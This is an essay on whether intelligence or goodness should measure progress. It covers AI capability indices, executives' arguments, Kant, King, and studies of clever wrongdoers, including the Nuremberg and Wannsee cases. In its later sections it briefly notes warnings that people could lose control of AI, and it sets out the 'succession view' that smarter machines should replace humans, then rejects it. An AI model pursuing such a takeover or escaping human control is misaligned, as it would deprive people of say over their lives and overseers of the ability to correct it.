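# Intelligence and goodness as measures of progress, in people and in machines

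## What does it mean to judge progress by intelligence?

Progress is change for the better, so anyone who says that a person, a society or a machine has made progress needs some idea of what counts as better. Intelligence is a popular measure. People credit it with science, medicine and industry, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) advertise each new system by its scores on tests of intelligence. Critics reply that intelligence is as useful for bad ends as for good ones. They point out that brilliant, manipulative people have done great harm, and argue that we should judge the moral qualities of people and machines separately. The two sides disagree partly about facts and partly because they use words differently, especially "intelligence" and "progress".

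### Two senses of "intelligence"

IQ tests are meant to measure general mental ability, the factor common to performance on many different mental tasks. People who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at arithmetic and shape puzzles, and an IQ score estimates whatever lies behind that tendency. In Christianity Today's *Don't Conflate Intelligence with Value*, Chris Krycho, a software engineer with a divinity degree, accepts that such tests predict how people will do at college and, broadly, in a knowledge economy, but he denies that intelligence is one thing that a single number could capture. In his view, nobody can say whether an elephant or a dolphin is more intelligent without first naming a task, since an elephant cannot hunt fish by echolocation and a dolphin cannot pull fruit from a tree with its nose.

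AI researchers often use "intelligence" in a wider sense. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered dozens of definitions and included their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts. The "wide range" requirement excludes a program that can only play chess, however well. The definition includes goals because, as Legg and Hutter argue in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the intelligence of an agent with no objective would have no observable consequences. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places their definition alongside Wang's, which emphasizes adapting when knowledge and resources are short.

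Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence places no limit on what the goals may be. A burglar who can get into any house in any city shows intelligence by this definition, and so does a surgeon who can operate in any hospital. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that the definition applies equally to humans and machines, and concludes that when two agents of very different intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. Intelligence in this sense is the ability to learn, reason, solve problems and achieve goals. This leaves open whether a very high degree of intelligence would push an agent towards good goals. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For AI systems, the more modest word is "capability", which means what a system can do, usually as measured by its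 scores on sets of tasks.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

Goodness is the moral quality of what an agent cares about and how it treats others. A finance director might teach trainees that falsifying accounts is wrong because investors lose savings they would never have risked, employees lose jobs and pensions, and honest firms lose business to dishonest competitors. She might believe these reasons, which are sound, and still falsify her own firm's accounts that evening to protect her bonus.

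She has moral competence, which is knowing and reasoning well about right and wrong, but she lacks enough moral motivation, which is being moved to do what is right. She would have got full marks on a written ethics exam, which is one reason tests of moral qualities are hard to build. Intelligence might help with moral competence, since reasoning about right and wrong is a kind of reasoning, but it is less obvious that it would help with moral motivation. A cleverer director might well give a better lecture, but she might also be better at forging accounts.

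Wisdom is good judgement about which ends to pursue, and about how to act when values conflict or knowledge is limited. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 review of GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says the model has very high intelligence but very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, based on his own impressions and a collection of users' comments, some of them enthusiastic. Even so, his complaint makes sense only if intelligence and wisdom are different things.

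### Three kinds of progress

Technological progress means that people can do new things, or do things they already did more cheaply. Progress in welfare means that people have better lives, with longer lifespans, less illness and enough to eat. Moral progress is lasting improvement in moral beliefs, conduct or institutions.

Enlightenment writers tended not to separate technological advances from gains in welfare or morality. The Marquis de Condorcet expected slavery to disappear, literacy to spread, inequality between the sexes to lessen, harsh prisons to be reformed and poverty to decline. The end of poverty would be a gain in welfare, whereas the end of slavery is also a moral gain, even if it makes nobody richer. His older contemporary Turgot, writing in 1750, had treated advances in the arts and sciences as the basis for improvements in manners, laws and institutions. This causal claim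 may be true, but it needs evidence, because a technological advance such as a more accurate missile does not benefit its victims, and a parliament can abolish a cruel punishment without new technology.

### Three claims in one slogan

A "main measure" is a single quality that someone uses whenever they compare people, machines or societies, counting more of it as better. A person who uses intelligence as the main measure may be making any of three claims.

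One view is that intelligence is valuable in itself, so a more intelligent world would be better even if nobody in it were happier, healthier or kinder. Another is that intelligence is the main cause of other good things, so anyone who wants cures, wealth or just laws should want more intelligence first. The most modest view is that intelligence is the most convenient measure, because welfare and virtue are hard to measure, while test scores are easy to collect and correlate closely enough with what matters to stand in for it.

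Each claim needs different evidence. To test whether intelligence is valuable in itself, we can imagine two worlds equal in health, happiness and kindness, one with cleverer inhabitants, and consider whether that world is better. Statistics cannot settle that question. Whether intelligence is the chief cause of other goods is a question for history and data. To be a yardstick, intelligence only has to correlate reliably with those goods. A thermometer reading is a good guide to a fever because the two rise together, even though the reading does not cause the fever and nobody values it for its own sake. A chief cause can also be a poor yardstick, just as petrol moves a car but the fuel gauge does not show where the car is going.

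Krycho's essay argues that if our duties to others depended on their intelligence, we would owe less to infants and to people with dementia than to a brilliant mathematician, which he calls perverse. He appeals to the Gospel of Matthew, though the argument works without it. This objection defeats the claim that intelligence gives a being its worth, but not the other claims about intelligence and progress. Someone could accept it and still hold that intelligence is the chief cause of the medicine that keeps newborns alive. Worth in this sense also differs from goodness, since a newborn has a full claim on our care but no moral character yet. The claims are not entirely independent, however. If intelligence had no connection with health, prosperity or decency, it would be neither their chief cause nor a yardstick for them.

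### The yardstick in use: two AI indices

In AI, people already rank whole systems by a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It combines scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and in June 2026 it drew on 41 of them. No benchmark stays useful for long, because scores bunch together as models approach 100 per cent, and few models have taken every test. Epoch's solution comes from Item Response Theory, a method that Epoch AI traces to educational testing, where examiners needed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded and some of its safety researchers helped to write, sets out the approach. In simplified form:

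$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The fitting procedure infers the difficulties from models that have taken several of the same tests. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50 per cent, and one at 160 about 88 per cent. Between 170 and 180 the expected score rises only from 98 to nearly 100 per cent, so comparing models at those two levels requires harder benchmarks.

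The scale has no maximum and no natural zero. Epoch AI set it by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. It compares the index to an IQ test because both aim to measure a broad ability behind many separate skills. One Epoch AI analysis gives this comparison some support, finding an average rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, though from relatively few observations. But the comparison is loose, because IQ researchers compare members of one species, while a set of AI models spans several generations. Newer models may lead on every test simply because their makers improved everything at once.

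Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at the top of the ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167, so which model ranked higher depended on the task. According to Mowshowitz, their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, have since tied for the top of the index.

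The second index is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. The company relaunched the index on 27 October 2026. It is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories that count equally.

| Category (25% each) | Test and weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, 15% | Produce documents for long business projects |
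| | AutomationBench-AA, 5% | Carry out office workflows across several apps |
| | GDP.pdf, 5% | Answer questions on long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, 15% | Write changes that a software project's maintainer would accept |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 10% | Complete tasks at a computer's command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, 15% | Carry out scientific research workflows |
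| | CritPt v2 (hard subset), 10% | Solve research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience, 15% | Recall facts without inventing them |
| | HLE-Diamond, 10% | Answer very hard reasoning and knowledge questions |

Two items touch on conduct. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology, AutomationBench-AA gives a model no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail, a condition that was true at the start and that the model had to preserve. A third of AA-Omniscience's weight, or 5 per cent of the whole index, rewards a low rate of invented answers. Both are standards of reliability, which a disciplined criminal could also meet. As the company describes them, none of the nine items rewards fairness or refusing a harmful job. Epoch chooses its benchmarks for being diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and does not list moral conduct as a criterion either.

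Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65, against a median of 40 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The lead changes quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 at the October relaunch, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then passed it with 59, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A model's score also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting, which costs about $1 a task, and 58 at its highest, which costs about $10. Mowshowitz remarks that when Fable 5.2 runs one setting below its maximum, the leading models tie at 62.

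A record score on Epoch's index can overstate a model's usefulness, even in office work and leaving moral questions aside. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including both leaders of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own daily work. None met the standard that Epoch would expect of an employee. AI companies also do not treat more capability as better in every case. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes how GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI restricted the model to approved security customers.

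### "Superhuman" at what?

When a system outscores people on such tests, commentators often call it superhuman. Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*. In September 2023 she asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI, how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks the label reduces being human to performing tasks, and so hides the things about being human that people care about most. She shares Bengio's worry about powerful, unreliable systems in defence and critical infrastructure, but thinks he can make that case without calling them superhuman.

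Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, uses the task-based standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from November 2026. He defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies. He adds that his definition excludes dealing with other people and with the physical world, and Vallor's complaint applies to people who leave out that caveat.

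Her essay asserts that present systems have no consciousness or feeling, which some philosophers of mind would dispute and future evidence might cast doubt on. Her argument that even a perfect record at tasks would not make a thing more than human is more secure, and the large gains in test scores since 2024 do not weaken it. An engineer might answer that "superhuman at chess" describes skill at chess and implies nothing about anyone's worth. That seems right for narrow uses, but it no longer holds when a speaker moves from "this system outscores people" to "this system is better than people". The second statement is a claim about what is valuable in itself, which no benchmark score can support.

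## What is the case for putting intelligence first?

People who put intelligence first usually defend it as a cause of other good things. Somebody has to work out how to get things as different as a malaria vaccine, a cheaper battery and a fairer tax code, and a better problem-solver is more likely to succeed. Like money, intelligence helps with almost any plan, so people have a reason to want more of it now even if they have no idea which problems the next generation will face.

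### Intelligence as the cause of other goods

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a very broad version of this argument in his essay "The Gentle Singularity", excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025). He calls intelligence and energy the fundamental limits on human progress and expects both to become abundant in the 2030s. With enough intelligence to produce ideas and enough energy to carry them out, he writes, we "can theoretically have anything else". He said much the same in a 2019 recording that The Intercept replayed, in which he spoke of eliminating poverty, solving climate change and curing a great deal of disease.

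Altman sells the product he is praising, and Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls him "hardly a disinterested observer". That doesn't refute him, but it is a reason to look for better evidence than his word. His own wording also weakens the claim, because he adds "and good governance" in brackets to the "intelligence and energy" needed for "anything else". Intelligence helps people to govern well, but so do honesty and a willingness to give up power after losing an election. If abundance depends on those too, then intelligence and energy are not the only limits on progress.

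In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, recalled the business plan he took to puzzled investors in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." By "everything else" he mainly meant the big questions in science and medicine. His best example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The shape gives biologists clues about what the protein does and where a drug might act on it. Fifty years of laboratory work had produced about 150,000 structures. DeepMind used AlphaFold to predict some 200 million, and Hassabis says that three million researchers in 190 countries now use the results, including some who work on malaria and others who work on crops that can withstand a changing climate. Solving one hard problem saved work on many others,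 as we would expect from the causal argument.

Hassabis admits that there are too few such cases. He says there should be twenty AlphaFolds by now, and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and cure it. His account also shows that much of AlphaFold's benefit came from DeepMind's decision to give the structures away instead of selling access to them. That decision took no scientific brilliance, and Hassabis doubts that every company would have made it. He adds that some diseases of poor countries get little research because drug companies cannot make money from treating them. Curing those diseases requires someone willing to pay for the work as well as scientific ability.

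### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more careful version of the causal argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works ten to a hundred times faster than a person, and he asks how much good it would do. Economists ask how much one more unit of labour or capital adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei wants people to think about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, and he lists five things that could limit them.

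- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide and animals age at their own pace, and scientists often cannot design one experiment until they have the result of another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence might not help them much, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies pulling on one another by gravity, tiny errors in measurement grow quickly. Even a vastly better mind could predict only a little further ahead.
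- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments slow many changes. Amodei thinks that some of these constraints protect people and that others are wasteful.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, however clever its designer.

A made-up example shows why the returns diminish. Suppose that a new drug takes six years of thinking and four years of waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. If researchers think $s$ times faster, the whole project takes

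$$T = \frac{6}{s} + 4 \text{ years.}$$

If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 years instead of ten. Any further speedup saves at most about seven more months, because the project takes four years even with infinitely fast thinking.

Amodei thinks the four-year minimum could fall to one year if clever researchers invented a laboratory test to replace three years of animal and human studies. They could also run many projects at once. He therefore expects other factors to limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects intelligence to overcome many of them later. For biology, he guesses that powerful AI would make major discoveries at least ten times as often, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten. He doubts that a century's progress could fit into a single year, because too many experiments would have to succeed at the first attempt.

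Amodei's main evidence is that the same few researchers often make several of the big discoveries, and that many of these discoveries could have come sooner. CRISPR, now a tool for editing genes, is part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists knew of it in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could repurpose it. If they lacked only the idea, smarter biologists would have saved decades. But hindsight makes this argument look stronger than it is, because nobody keeps a list of the ideas that looked just as promising in the 1980s and led nowhere. Amodei himself says his forecasts are guesses and follow no rigorous method.

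Others think he is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that these bottlenecks can't be sped up or circumvented. That is a fair challenge about clinical trials but a much weaker one about the speed of light. Even on Amodei's view, though, intelligence would have an enormous effect on medicine. The limits he describes are a far stronger objection to Altman's "anything else" than to the claim that intelligence is a major cause of progress.

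### Knowing how and being able to

A mind that knows exactly what to do may still lack the means to do it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made this point on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, in remarks that appear in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). He said that power belongs both to an AI system and to the environment in which people deploy it, and that people control that environment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. He told Yascha Mounk of Persuasion that AI's effects will unfold over decades rather than months. If he is right, a brilliant plan for ending poverty will do little until ministries, banks and schools change how they work.

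The podcaster Dwarkesh reached a similar view in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He had defined intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, by success in achieving goals, and someone asked him whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. By that definition, Stalin would rank above all three. Dwarkesh concluded that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate, and much less from brilliant scheming.

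Legg and Hutter can answer this objection because their definition measures how well an agent does in many environments. Stalin's party and secret police belonged to one environment. Without them, he would have been just as intelligent but much less able to get his way. This answer defends the definition, but it also supports Narayanan's point about power, since Stalin's results depended heavily on his environment.

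Dwarkesh also argues, more convincingly, that the benefits of intelligence mostly go to other people. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, but Britain grew strong because it had many people like him. Dwarkesh cites Garett Jones's finding that IQ correlates only modestly with individual income but strongly with national outcomes. The proposed explanation is that smarter societies save more and cooperate better. The causation could also run the other way, since rich countries can afford better schools and healthier childhoods, which may raise test scores. One of the British successes Dwarkesh mentions is a global empire, which the people it conquered would not have considered progress.

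Intelligence still matters for power. One of Dwarkesh's readers asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably they could not, but many people who are clever enough to be president never get near the job.

### Disputes about what to want

The historian H. W. Brands doubts that a lack of intelligence explains most of our troubles. People who disagree about abortion start from different premises, he argues, and no amount of intelligence will bring them to the same conclusion. Two equally clever voters may disagree about a government programme because one of them minds bureaucratic waste more. As a test, he asks us to imagine deciding whether our political opponents get the latest AI model. If we thought stupidity was their problem, we would hand it over, since they would soon agree with us. Brands expects many people to refuse because they would see it as arming the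 enemy.

His test shows that people don't believe their opponents are merely confused, but not that they are right about this. Many political disputes mix values with facts, including one of Brands's own examples, his worry that inequality undermines democracy. Good research could help settle whether it does, and a voter who changed her mind about the evidence might change her vote. The objection is stronger where people agree on the facts but want different things. It is also stronger in politics than in medicine, where almost everyone wants fewer children to die of malaria.

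Brands says wisdom is what societies usually lack, and he proposes an artificial version. A program called Plato would collect everyone's views on the national budget, weigh how widely and how deeply people hold them, and draft a compromise that Congress had agreed in advance to accept or reject as a whole. But somebody would have to decide how much a strong feeling in a small group counts against a mild preference in a large one, which is the kind of disagreement the program was supposed to resolve.

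### Useful for bad goals too

The causal argument is attractive because it applies to nearly every goal, but that includes bad goals. Most plans involve similar work, such as finding out facts, foreseeing obstacles and winning people's help. Someone who can spot the weak point in a hospital's supply of medicines could fix it or use it to steal the medicines. Intelligence makes both plans more likely to succeed, so we can't conclude from its usefulness alone that more of it makes the world better. We also need to know what the people and machines that have it are trying to do.

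AI executives recognise this. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, expects that AI could soon contribute more to progress than anyone or anything else in nearly every field. He expects it to accelerate research on weapons as well as biology, and warns that people could lose control of it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei begins his discussion of the dangers with the same definition of powerful AI that he had used to describe the benefits. His hopeful forecasts, including the one for medicine, depend on AI behaving well as well as being intelligent. He lists laws and the risk of hurting people among the limits on what AI can achieve, and adds that an aligned AI would not want to cross them. "Aligned" here means, at least, unwilling to break the law or harm people to get a result.

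Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies that people could use AI to design deadly viruses but could also use it to develop vaccines against them, and that a ban would take away both uses. This is a good argument against looking only at the harms, but it does not show that the two uses cancel out. Amodei's limits suggest one reason why they might not. A vaccine maker has to run trials and win approval, and someone who releases a virus does not. Those steps took nine months for the mRNA vaccines against COVID, even though regulators moved unusually fast. Extra intelligence may therefore speed up an attack more than it speeds up the defence. Defenders could have the advantage in other fields, so the balance has to be worked out case by case.

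The problem would be much smaller if intelligence tended to produce good goals. Majid Rafizadeh, a political scientist, suggests that it might. He says that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and that a far greater mind might find cruelty self-defeating. He gives no data, and he says that he is not using "intelligence" in its traditional sense. If his sense already includes kindness, we can learn little from his observation about whether people who are better at solving problems are kinder. The related idea that reasoning has improved human morals over the centuries needs historical evidence.

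### Is intelligence good in itself?

On the causal argument, intelligence is valuable for what it brings, so people who already had health, peace and plenty would have no reason to want to be cleverer. They would still have one under perfectionism, the view in moral philosophy that a good life consists in developing the capacities central to human nature, whether or not this makes anyone happier. The traditional candidate for such a capacity, going back to Aristotle, is the ability to reason. Most people would refuse a pill that left them cheerful for life with the mind of a toddler, even if someone promised to look after them. A perfectionist can explain this by saying that they would lose something that matters apart from happiness.

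Hassabis seems to value understanding partly in this way. He told his Stanford audience that questions about the nature of time and reality drew him to physics, and that he would have found a way to work on AI in a university if DeepMind had failed.

But the pill example gives less support to intelligence as the main measure than it seems to. Losing most of one's mind can be terrible even if not every gain above the ordinary level is an equally large improvement. The example also doesn't show how to weigh reason against other goods. Few people would think they were better off after taking a pill that made them slightly cleverer and much crueller. Perfectionists can agree, because they can count friendship and moral character among the capacities worth developing. They can also include practical reason, the ability to choose worthwhile ends, which is closer to wisdom than to anything an IQ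 test measures.

The succession view extends the idea to machines. On this view, if machines become more intelligent than people and take over from them, that will be an advance, and people should prepare for it instead of resisting. The premise is that intelligence is what makes human beings valuable, and that it should make no difference whether it runs on brain cells or on silicon. A machine with more intelligence would then have more of what matters, and preferring people merely because we are people would be favouritism.

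The conclusion depends heavily on the starting premise. If Krycho is right that our duties to others do not depend on their intelligence, a cleverer machine does not matter more than a person. If the machine doesn't experience anything, a universe full of its discoveries would contain nobody to appreciate them. Even if such machines had richer lives than ours, it would not follow that they could take our place without our consent, just as a family that would make better use of your house has no right to move in. Wang rejects any "handover" of society to AI and wants a technology that leaves people with more say over their lives.

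### Measuring what can be measured

Someone who cares about kindness as much as intelligence may still prefer to measure intelligence, because we can at least tell who has done well on the test. Hassabis says that DeepMind, for example, began with computer games partly because they have clear objectives. Its first system lost at Pong, a simple bat-and-ball game, by 21 points to nil for what felt like months. Then it won a point, and soon it was winning games, so the scores left no doubt that it had improved. Moral and safety standards are harder to agree on. Hassabis says that leading scientists could not settle on even a short list of the checks and balances that AI needs.

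With clear scores, outsiders can test a company's claims and researchers can see when a favourite idea has failed. But what is easy to measure isn't necessarily important, and people who are rewarded for a score may raise it without improving what it is meant to measure. Amodei sees this danger in research on ageing. Scientists need biological markers that improve only if a treatment slows ageing, because otherwise they could spend years perfecting drugs that change a blood test result but don't slow ageing.

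The argument also relies on a sharper contrast between testable intelligence and disputed goodness than actually exists. People disagree about abortion, but hardly anyone defends a finance director who forges her firm's accounts, so a test of goodness could start with cases like hers. Tests of intelligence involve disputable choices too, such as the weights in the Artificial Analysis index.

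## What does the harm done by brilliant people prove?

Some cruel people are very clever. The best-known argument against using intelligence as the main measure of progress begins with them:

1. Some highly intelligent people have bad aims.
2. Intelligence makes people better at achieving their aims, so these people do more harm than they would if they were less able.
3. If more of a quality can make someone do more harm, then more of it does not always mean better.
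4. So intelligence should not be the main measure, and we should judge moral qualities separately.

Hardly anyone disputes that some clever people have bad aims, and on Legg and Hutter's definition it is close to trivial that intelligence helps them achieve those aims. The argument is weakest in its last step, which concludes that intelligence is a bad measure of progress. Good health helps a burglar rob more houses, yet everyone still counts a fall in illness as progress. A quality that people sometimes misuse can be a good measure if the misuse is rare or does little harm compared with the benefits. The argument therefore depends on how many clever people have bad aims, and on how the harm they do compares with the good that other clever people do.

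### Kant's villain and King's criminal

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that only a good will is good without limitation. By a good will he meant, roughly, a commitment to doing what is right because it is right. He wrote that natural gifts such as understanding, wit and judgement are good in many ways, but can become "extremely evil and harmful" in a person whose will is bad. He said much the same about courage, wealth, power, health and even happiness.

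Kant's best-known example is the cold-blooded villain. Kant says that composure makes the villain far more dangerous and also more abominable in our eyes. Most people would agree that a poisoner who calmly checks the dose is worse than one whose hands shake.

If Kant is right, whether intelligence is good depends on who has it. But he was asking what has unconditional worth, which is a different question from what makes the world better. He says a good will would keep its full worth even if it achieved nothing, like a jewel that shines by itself. A doctor who does her best and cures nobody may have a perfectly good will, but her patients are still ill. Someone who values intelligence as the chief cause of cures can accept everything Kant says here.

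Martin Luther King made a similar point about schooling in *The Purpose of Education* (1947), which he wrote for the campus newspaper as a student at Morehouse College. He complained that most of his fellow students wanted an education so that they could "trample over the masses". King wanted schools to teach people to weigh evidence and see through propaganda. But he warned that an education that stopped at efficiency could be a menace to society, because the most dangerous criminal may be a man "gifted with reason, but with no morals". He said the goal of true education was "intelligence plus character".

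King's example was Eugene Talmadge, a former governor of Georgia who had recently died. Talmadge belonged to Phi Beta Kappa, an honour society for outstanding students, and King thought he had one of the better minds in the state, perhaps in the country. Yet Talmadge considered King an inferior being. King's father later recalled his son asking what Talmadge had used all that precious knowledge for.

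Talmadge is a less clear case than the criminal with no morals. He was unjust, but he was also factually wrong to believe that black people are inferior, so a defender of intelligence could say that he should have thought harder. King would presumably answer that Talmadge was able to think harder and didn't. Either way, his intelligence alone does not explain the harm he could do, because he, like Stalin, owed much of his power to his position, though in Talmadge's case voters had put him there.

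People now apply King's phrase to machines. In Religion Unplugged's *What MLK Can Teach Us About Morality In An AI Era*, Walter Hesford, a former English professor, recalls proposing it as the theme of a school essay contest. Some teachers on the committee objected that "intelligence" would make people think of IQ, a supposedly innate trait. Hesford replies that King must have meant something teachable, because otherwise it could not be a goal of education.

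### Do people want villains to be competent?

Kant and King both expect us to be wary of ability in immoral people. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin, in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, tested whether people are. They reasoned that we can judge what someone is likely to intend from their morality, and how likely they are to succeed from their competence. We should therefore welcome competence much more in an honest neighbour than in a dishonest one.

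In one study, 99 students rated imaginary people described by pairs of adjectives, such as "honest" and "intelligent" or "dishonest" and "intelligent". Competence raised the ratings of moral people by 1.88 standard deviations and those of immoral people by 1.20. In another study, 640 people read short stories about someone pursuing a good or a bad goal. Competence raised the ratings of characters with good goals by 1.63 standard deviations and those of characters with bad goals by only 0.14, even though readers expected competent characters to be more likely to succeed whatever their goal.

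These results show that people value competence less in someone immoral, but it is less clear whether they count it as a defect. When Landy and colleagues asked 113 students directly, the students said they would prefer immoral people to be somewhat incompetent. They may have feared able villains, or felt that bad people don't deserve to be talented. To separate these explanations, the researchers asked 225 people how learning more about a man called Mike would change their opinion of him. If Mike was very immoral, they expected to think slightly worse of him on learning that he was competent, but a difference at least that large would occur about 7 per cent of the time even if competence had no effect. They also expected to think worse of him on learning that he was incompetent. If he was only slightly immoral, they expected competence to improve their opinion.

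In the last study, with 250 people, competence made no clear difference to opinions of an immoral man. Opinions did improve when people learned that a dishonest man was compassionate or that a callous man was honest. So there is good evidence that people discount ability in bad people, but only weak evidence for anything like Kant's claim that ability makes a villain more abominable. Ratings of imaginary people can show what the raters value, but not whether they are right to value it.

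People are also poor judges of whether ability and goodness go together. In *Unethical and Inept*, Stellar and Willer (2019) found across six studies with 1,567 participants that people judged wrongdoers, including those who had cheated on laboratory tasks, to be less competent, even though people generally believe that morality and competence are independent. When Landy and colleagues had people rate acquaintances and others they knew, the ratings for morality and competence had an average correlation of 0.53. Some of that correlation may reflect a real link between the traits. But if learning that a man cheats makes us think he is less skilled, then Rafizadeh's impression that the cleverest people he meets are among the kindest is weak evidence that they are. The same tendency could lead us to underestimate how capable a dishonest person is.

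### The Nuremberg scores

The American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave IQ tests to Nazi leaders on trial at Nuremberg. According to The Vintage News (2016), the 21 men tested had an average score of 128. The test, the Wechsler-Bellevue, classed scores of 128 and above as "very superior", a level reached by about 2.2 per cent of the population. The scores ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published a violently antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, who had run Germany's central bank.

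The examiners gave a German adaptation of an English-language test to prisoners whose lives were at stake, so a gap of a few points between two defendants' scores means little. Still, the average is so far above 100 that translation problems probably don't fully explain it.

A more serious difficulty is that these men were ministers, commanders and party leaders, not a random sample of clever people or even of Nazis. People who reach such positions in any modern state probably score well above average. To link high scores with atrocity, we would need to compare the defendants with people such as Allied ministers or German officials who refused to take part. Even among the defendants, intelligence doesn't separate the guilty from the innocent. The tribunal acquitted Schacht, who had the highest score, and sentenced Streicher, who had the lowest, to death.

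Admiral Karl Dönitz scored 138 on an IQ test, according to the website Famous Trials. In September 1942 he ordered German submarine crews not to rescue survivors from the enemy ships they sank. Writing that order didn't take great intelligence. Ability presumably helped Dönitz rise through the navy, but he could do harm on this scale only because the navy had given him a fleet and his captains followed orders.

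*The Nazi Ink Blots* (Sklar, 2016) reports that Gilbert and the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley both considered the defendants they interviewed legally sane, although they held opposing views of the men's personalities.

### The doctors at Wannsee

On 20 January 1942, fifteen senior officials met in a villa on the Wannsee, a lake in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Jasch and Kreutzmüller, in *The Participants*, report that ten of them had been to university and eight had doctorates. One of the fifteen, the Gestapo chief Heinrich Müller, had not finished high school. Jasch and Kreutzmüller add that a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get in the 1920s than today. German civil servants traditionally trained in law, so a meeting of equally senior officials on an unrelated subject would probably have included several people with doctorates too.

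Legal training did contribute something, because the work that followed the meeting raised questions of definition and procedure, which lawyers know how to handle. Reinhard Heydrich, who had called the meeting, asked each government office to appoint specialists for this next stage. At follow-up meetings in March and October, officials discussed how to treat people of partly Jewish descent, whether to sterilise them by force, and how to dissolve marriages between Jews and non-Jews. Jasch and Kreutzmüller describe a genocide that officials organised like a standard administrative procedure.

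The organisation mattered at least as much as anyone's intellect, and no one at the Wannsee Conference had to be a criminal genius. Dividing the work among offices let the perpetrators think of themselves as links in a chain who were not individually responsible. The plan also depended on people with much less authority. The House of the Wannsee Conference's *The Wannsee Conference Participants* reports that Adolf Eichmann's secretary, Ingeburg Werlemann, took notes at the meeting.

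Josef Bühler's career shows how an institution can lead an ordinarily ambitious person to do terrible things. He was a baker's son who earned a doctorate in law in 1932 and joined the Nazi Party in 1933, according to the House of the Wannsee Conference memorial. By 1940 he was state secretary in the German administration of occupied Poland. Jasch and Kreutzmüller place him among those who joined the party for opportunistic reasons once it had consolidated its power. If they are right, Bühler mainly wanted to advance his career, and under a decent government he might have done so blamelessly. That does not excuse him, and a Polish court sentenced him to death in 1948. But it does mean that the number of able people who do harm depends on what their employers reward as well as on their characters.

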